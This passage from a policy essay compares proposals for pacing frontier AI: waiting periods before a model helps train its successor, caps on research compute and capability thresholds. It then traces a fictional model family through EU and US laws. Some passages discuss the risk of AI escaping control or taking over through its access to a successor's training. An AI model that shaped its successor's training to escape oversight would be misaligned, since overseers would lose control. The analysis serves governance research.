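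The rule must also define which models have to wait. Applying "significantly greater capabilities" requires a baseline and a way to measure the difference from it. annawang would cover a whole model family as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This baseline prevents a developer from escaping the rule through many small steps. A developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty, and weak models would be exempt. But the proposal gives no number for "substantially", so an authority would still have to choose the tests and the threshold.

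In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes an amendment that would tie the wait to public release. A model would have to be available to the public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. One practical advantage is that everyone can see when a company releases a model. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one.

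The argument is persuasive if the fear is that a model will escape control, since a model that does AI research has access to its successor's training. It is weaker for misuse, because a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon may be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted employees. A release would also let competitors distil the model during the wait. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, but outsiders could still copy its other skills.

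### Defining recursive self-improvement

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which Amodei defines as using AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. A law that banned everything within this definition would forbid ordinary engineering. If it banned only what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which people no longer take part, it would not apply until very late, and a company could try to avoid it by having one employee approve each step without really understanding it.

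Amodei's waiting rule falls between these extremes by forbidding the new model to enhance the capabilities of later ones. Writing training examples for the next model clearly counts as enhancement. Repairing data-centre software or summarising research papers for an engineer is harder to classify. So is safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

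A model's influence can also pass through several generations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a regulated model that helps discover a more efficient design. The developer uses that design to train a second model with less compute than the threshold, and the second model discovers another design. They ask whether the later models should count as regulated because of their origins, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. They are discussing compute thresholds, but anyone drafting a law on recursive self-improvement would have to answer the same questions.

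A legislature could instead define recursive self-improvement by its speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates to calculate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. But METR's range for the total acceleration is too wide to support an enforceable speed limit. A list of forbidden tasks seems more practical. It might include choosing experiments, producing training data and changing training code without human review. The list would have gaps, but an engineer could tell on any given day whether a task was allowed.

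### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a wait. Lifland gives results for two milestones. The first is when AI can do all AI research as well as the best human researchers. Lifland and Halstead's group describes this roughly as the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The later one is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

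*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The table combines its results with Lifland's medians.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
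| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait. In simplified form:

research speed today = f(ability of the best model W days ago)

Here W is the length of the wait, and f describes how much a model of a given ability speeds up research. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured, the newest model can handle tasks only 1.1 times as long as a model from 14 days earlier can. After 60 days the ratio is about 1.5, and after 90 days about 1.8. The wait delays research more as AI takes over more of the work, which helps explain why the later milestones move further.

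Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so it would probably gain less time. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only a trial. Lifland gives medians from wide distributions and stresses that the uncertainty is high. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same underlying model.

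In a variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, the forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI gets better at designing experiments whose measured results reflect real value. If this skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes for research judgment in general, the variant predicts automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is much larger than the delay from any of the proposed waits. Uncertainty about the date doesn't translate directly into uncertainty about the delay, but the "two months" figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

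The direction of the result is more believable than the exact numbers. Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that the proposed wait would not provide that much time. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had briefly discussed a much longer wait, under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. At METR's rate, the newest model could then handle tasks more than five times as long as those the models doing the research could handle.

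Whether or not these forecasts are right, even a short wait gives testers a fixed period with a model before it can influence its successor, and lets a company practise holding a model back.

### Capping compute for research

A cap on research compute does not require defining what counts as a new model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to move some of that computing power from capability research to other work.

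| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen requests and answers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by a year. They think this would probably still be too little time to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use the year to put stronger rules in place. The cap would apply whether people or AI systems did the research, so a company couldn't escape it by disputing what counts as recursive self-improvement.

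A company could still argue about what counts as "capability research". In Larsen and Dean's example, the company trains on 2% of its customer traffic, and they apparently count that part towards the capped total. With 51% of compute serving customers, this adds about one percentage point, for a total of 20%. Reinforcement learning that makes a model both safer and more capable would be harder to classify.

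Failed experiments would have to count as well, because researchers learn from them. The European guidelines let developers leave them out of a model's training total, which makes sense for measuring one model but would make a cap on research ineffective. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide a substantial part of their work if they didn't have to count repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. An auditor would also need to check whether a developer rents computers or has a partner do research on its behalf.

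A percentage cap doesn't hold research at a fixed amount either. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by about three-quarters at first. But if the company's total compute grew by 180% a year, the rate that ronbodkin's variant assumes, research compute would return to its original level after about 17 months. The cap also favours the largest companies. If one company has ten times as much compute as a rival, 15% of its compute is more than the rival's total.

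Economists have begun to ask where the freed compute should go. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute early from customers to safety research reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

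That result seems to weaken the case for a cap, especially one that gives most of the freed compute to customers. But Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it excludes the long slowdowns that supporters of a cap want. The result also depends on how much extra compute would add to safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well.

### Caps or capability thresholds

Amodei would rather block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The burden then falls on models that might be dangerous, and companies have a reason to invest in better safeguards because those safeguards let them proceed. A cap, by contrast, slows harmless and dangerous research alike, however careful the company is.

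Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a version of this approach in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover argues that blocking the model may come too late, and that it doesn't prevent the theft of discoveries from a company that never deployed a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under strong pressure to continue, auditors might accept weak arguments and give the company an endorsement it hadn't earned.

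The second objection fits what happened with Anthropic's risk reports, when METR and the company disagreed about whether the models might have crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor can check chip use more easily than a claim about what a model will do. But a company that stayed within its 15% cap could still train a dangerous model and publish the weights, so a cap can't replace approval for acts that nobody can reverse.

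Supporters of slower development also disagree about caps and waiting periods. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and a colleague (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate the two about equally but slightly prefer caps. Politics aside, they would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term advantages. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers restricting internal deployment. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that the idea of slowing development has become popular before anyone has settled how to do it, and that each possible mechanism has flaws.

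China also complicates any American speed limit. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. But Lifland and Halstead's group points out that a domestic limit would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

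## One model family traced through the rules

The rules are easier to compare when they all apply to the same model. The model family, companies, dates and test scores below are fictional, but the laws are real.

The case is set in 2027. Developer A earns and spends about $5 billion a year on AI but has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. On 1 January it starts pretraining a model on 25,000 chips, which together perform about 10^19 useful operations a second, and plans to stop at 7 × 10^25 FLOP. On 20 March it decides to add continued training and reinforcement learning. Four smaller companies then build on the published model. The last column gives scores on an imaginary hacking test, on which A's last approved model scores 100.

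| Date | Step | New compute (FLOP) | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | A's staff start using a checkpoint | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 120 |
| 23 March | A finishes pretraining | 2 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 124 |
| 15 April | A finishes continued training | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 130 |
| 8 May | A finishes reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 170 |
| 1 June | A publishes the weights | None | 1.1 × 10^26 | 170 |
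| 1 August | B fine-tunes A's model | 4 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^26 | 190 |
| 1 September | C distils A's model into a new student | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 155 |
| 1 October | D merges B's model with another fine-tune of A's | Almost none | 1.15 × 10^26 | 220 |
| 1 November | E gives A's model tools and 100 times the run-time budget | None | 1.1 × 10^26 | 300 |

The other fine-tune that D used took 10^24 FLOP. D's total includes A's training only once. Adding the two parents' totals would count it twice and give 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

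To apply three of the rules, we have to assume some details. Suppose one rule requires every company that trains, changes or uses these models to test them on 1 January and 1 July, and to get approval for any model that scores 150 or more. The delta rule requires a company to measure each version before using it outside containment, and to get approval if it scores more than 25% above the last approved version. We assume the authority approves each application immediately, so the newly approved version becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Standing supervision covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, so it applies only to company A.

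For the real laws, the table shows when a notification or reporting duty begins, since an approval duty with the same trigger would begin then too. "Before" and "after" are relative to when someone could first use the new ability outside tests. "Disputed" means the wording allows more than one reading or lawyers disagree.

| Step | 10^26 cumulative rule | EU rules | 15% rule | Six-monthly test | Delta from last approved version | Standing supervision |
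|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starts pretraining | No | A, before | No | No | No | A, before |
| A uses a checkpoint | No | A, disputed | No | No | No (+20%) | A, before |
| A continues training | A, before | No new duty | No | No | A, before (+30%) | A, before |
| A adds reinforcement learning | A, before | No new duty | A, halfway through | A, after | A, before (+31%) | A, before |
| A publishes the weights | A, by the release | A, before | A, already covered | A, after | No (0%) | A, before |
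| B fine-tunes | B, disputed | B, disputed | No | B, after | No (+12%) | No |
| C distils | No, disputed in New York | C, before, basic duties only | No | C, after | C, disputed | No |
| D merges | D, disputed | D, disputed | No | D, after | D, before (+29%) | No |
| E adds tools | No | No, with one exception | No | E, after | E, before (+76%) | No |

### Developer A's own steps

The EU rules apply first. A plans to use seven times the European compute threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of making that plan, although training doesn't pass 10^25 FLOP until 12 January. Under the Commission's guidelines, A gives its estimate to two significant figures, here 7.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't describe a second notice when A raises its plan to 1.1 × 10^26. As Orrick notes, the one-third test applies only to outsiders, so A can add 57% to its original compute without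 creating a new model.

A's use of the checkpoint in February is harder to classify. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A checkpoint that answers customers' support requests probably counts as on the market, while one that only writes research code probably doesn't. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A could therefore argue that it had no risk-assessment duties in February, despite the Commission's lifecycle rule.

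The checkpoint has used only half the U.S. threshold of 10^26. However, A's decision on 20 March to continue brings it under *California SB 53* (2025), which defines a frontier developer as someone who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. New York's act has the same wording, so both laws cover A 37 days before the total passes 10^26 on 26 April. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't mention intentions, so A could argue for the later date.

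The House bill also gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, register and hire an auditor. A very large developer has 90 days to hire its licensed assessor. Counting from 26 April, A's deadline is 25 July, almost eight weeks after it published the weights. Counting from 20 March, the deadline is 18 June, which is still after publication. A would still owe a public report on 1 June, but the risk assessments in that report are those made under the framework, which A wouldn't yet need to have. The rule in the table's supervision column avoids this delay because it depends on spending alone. Supervisors already inside the company in February could have asked what the checkpoint was doing.

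Under the 15% rule, A's later training counts because continued training alone is 29% of the pretraining compute. The counted total passes 10^26 halfway through reinforcement learning, when the model has already gained some of its new ability.

The delta rule applies twice before release, at scores of 130 and 170. But it doesn't apply to the release itself, because publishing weights leaves the score unchanged. A legislature that measured only ability would therefore have to require separate approval for publication or count a change in who can use the model as part of the delta. The six-monthly test does worse, because the model crosses the danger threshold by early May and the next test falls on 1 July, a month after its weights are published.

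Publishing the weights doesn't reduce A's European duties. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

### The four companies that build on the model

#### B's fine-tune

B's 4 × 10^24 FLOP is 3.6% of A's total, far below both the 15% rule's limit of 1.65 × 10^25 and the European limit of 3.7 × 10^25. B becomes the provider only if it can't find out or estimate A's total, because the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 then applies.

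B could easily not know how much compute A used, which decides B's status, even though the AI Office may know. According to the European Commission's FAQ, A must include its computational resources in its technical documentation for the AI Office. The FAQ also lists what A must give the companies that build on its model. That list includes the architecture, the parameters and information about the training data, but not compute.

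B doesn't need the exact figure, though, because its fine-tune used less than a third of the original model's compute as long as A used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A's public report under California law would be good evidence that it did, since the state requires such reports only for models above 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines don't specify whether a lower bound like this counts as an estimate, but it should, because no value above 10^26 would change the answer.

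In America, the dispute is over whether A's training compute counts towards B's total. California's and New York's wording favours B, because it refers to the compute "the person" has used, and B has used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Curl, however, reads California's definition the other way. The House bill's test doesn't depend on what the person has used, so B's position under it is as uncertain as the small tax company's.

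#### C's student

C trained its student from random weights, and its total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP includes the compute used to generate A's answers. That total is just below the European threshold, but the Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. C could also lower its total by publishing the generated answers, since the compute used to generate public data doesn't count.

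C still has the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider. The Commission could also designate the student as a systemic-risk model because of what it can do. But C's extra duties would begin only when the Commission notified C, probably after customers had started using the model.

At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, C's student cost about $12.5 million, so New York's deleted distillation clause could have covered it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) reproduces that clause. An article in the National Law Review still treats distilled models as covered if the company has more than $500 million in revenue. The New York State Senate's amended text no longer supports that reading, so the argument that the student is not covered is much stronger.

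The tenfold correction for distillation that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed would leave C just below the American threshold but put it above the European one. Their proposal to cover every student of a covered teacher would include C in both places.

A delta rule has no obvious baseline for C, which has never had a model approved. If the baseline is A's model, the student needs no approval, because it scores 9% lower. If the student counts as C's first application, it needs approval whatever its score. The statute would have to specify which applies. Treating the student as a first application seems safer, because C's safeguards may be very different from A's.

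#### D's merge

D has trained nothing, but a literal reading of the European guidelines would make it a provider. The Commission counts the training behind all merged weights in a model's compute, and the one-third test uses the same definition of training compute. On that reading, D modified B's model by adding another model that took 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 97% of B's total. The more natural reading counts only the compute D spent on the modification, which is almost nothing. Even if D had to count the other model's own fine-tuning, that would be less than 1% of B's total.

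The American dispute is the same as for B, but D has a stronger case because it has used no training compute. If D were an accredited New York university doing academic research, the state's act wouldn't apply to it.

The delta rule works better here. D's model scores 29% above A's approved version, so D needs approval before using it. It scores only 16% above B's model, but B never needed approval, so B's model isn't a baseline. D might not know it needs approval unless it runs the required test, and nobody else would have a compute record that revealed the merge.

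#### E's tools

E's system has the highest score in the family, but none of the compute rules covers it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act. If A had added the same tools and they made a risk assessment necessary, the House bill would have required A to publish a report on a substantial modification, but E has no obligations for the same change.

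Converting run-time use into training compute wouldn't help either, because A's model was already above the threshold and a higher total triggers nothing new. E's hundredfold budget could raise the total to about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP at the rate Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

The European exception depends on A's licence. Suppose A supplied the model only outside the EU and clearly prohibited its distribution and use inside the EU. If E then built the model into a system and sold that system in the EU, the Commission would treat E as the model's provider, even if E had not changed the model's weights.

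The delta rule requires E to apply for approval only if the authority tests whole systems, because a test of the weights alone would show no difference. The six-monthly test also depends on testing the whole system, and it comes late for all four companies. They next test on 1 January 2028, when B's model will have been in use for five months, C's for four, D's for three and E's for two.

### Smaller and more frequent updates

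Suppose A divides its last 4 × 10^25 FLOP into 40 updates of 10^24 each. Every update takes about 28 hours, and A publishes the weights after each one instead of waiting until June.

The date when California's and New York's laws start to apply to A could now change. With a single plan for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, A clearly intended from 20 March to pass the threshold. With daily updates, it could claim that it never planned beyond the next one. The 30th update brings the total to exactly 10^26, so only the 31st exceeds the threshold. By then the public would already have 30 updated versions, none of which needed a report. Investigators might find a budget or chip order that showed a longer plan, but applying the law would then depend on proving what A's managers intended.

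B's European result also changes if it divides its work into four monthly updates of 10^24 FLOP. If B doesn't know A's total, a single fine-tune of the same total size exceeds the fallback limit, but each update uses less than a third of that limit. The guidelines don't cover successive modifications, so it is disputed whether the updates should be counted together.

The result under the 15% rule doesn't change, because Pistillo and Villalobos count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". A's total fine-tuning compute passes 15% of its pretraining compute during the 11th update, and all of it counts from then on. Without the words "or in the aggregate", each update would be assessed separately at 1.4% of pretraining compute, and A's counted total would stay at 7 × 10^25 however long the updates continued.

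The delta rule also gives the same result, since A still compares each version with the last approved one. But A would have to run the test 40 times in about six and a half weeks, so the test would need to be cheap to run. The dates of the six-monthly test also stay the same, but the public would get each improvement sooner and have longer to use it before July.

Supervisors would see the same work in smaller pieces. Once A had an assessor, the House bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to monitor significant changes in risk. That power wouldn't depend on the size of any one update, but someone would still have to notice that the updates together had changed the risk significantly.

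### A sale between stages

Suppose A keeps to its original stages but sells the model to an unrelated start-up, F, on 15 April, after 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training. F does the reinforcement learning and publishes the weights in June. The finished model is identical to the one in the first version of the case.

The result under the 10^26 rule changes from clear to disputed. A has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and no longer intends to use more, while F has used only 2 × 10^25. On a literal reading of California's definition, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. On the other reading, F's total includes A's compute, so F must file the report. New York's act defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could combine the two companies' compute if they had planned the sale to avoid the law.

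The sale might not leave a record. New York's act and the House bill both require a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, but at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, this model doesn't yet qualify as one. If A had waited until May to sell, the House bill would have required it to file by the day of the sale, provided the 90-day grace period had ended.

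In the EU, F's reinforcement learning now counts as a modification by an outsider. It uses 22% of A's compute, so F doesn't become the provider under the one-third test. If F had bought the model on 23 March and done both later stages itself, it would have used 57% and become the provider. The date of the sale therefore determines whether F is the provider, even though the final weights are the same.

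If A supplied the model to F in the EU, A has put it on the market and is responsible for it as a provider, even though F added the most dangerous ability. F might also be a provider because it publishes the model under its own name. The guidelines include no example of the sale of an unfinished model, so this point is disputed.

The 15% rule gives the same result as before, because F's 22% counts towards a total of 1.1 × 10^26 whoever owns the weights. But Pistillo and Villalobos don't say which company would have to report it.

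The model would lose its standing supervision when it moved to F, because F is too small to qualify and the supervisors would stay with A. Under the House bill, F would have no duty to register and no assessor. If the Secretary of Commerce had already issued an emergency order against A over a frontier model, the order would bind A's "successors and assigns", including a buyer of that model. The bill has no similar clause for routine supervision.

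For the delta rule and the six-monthly test, the result depends on whether F inherits A's history. If F takes over the approved baseline of 130, its score of 170 requires approval before use. If it doesn't, F has the same problem as C. A test calendar that restarted with each new owner could also postpone the July test until October. A legislature could prevent both problems by attaching the baseline, the test dates and any conditions of approval to the weights, and by requiring the seller to hand over the records too. F would then have to test in July, as A would have.
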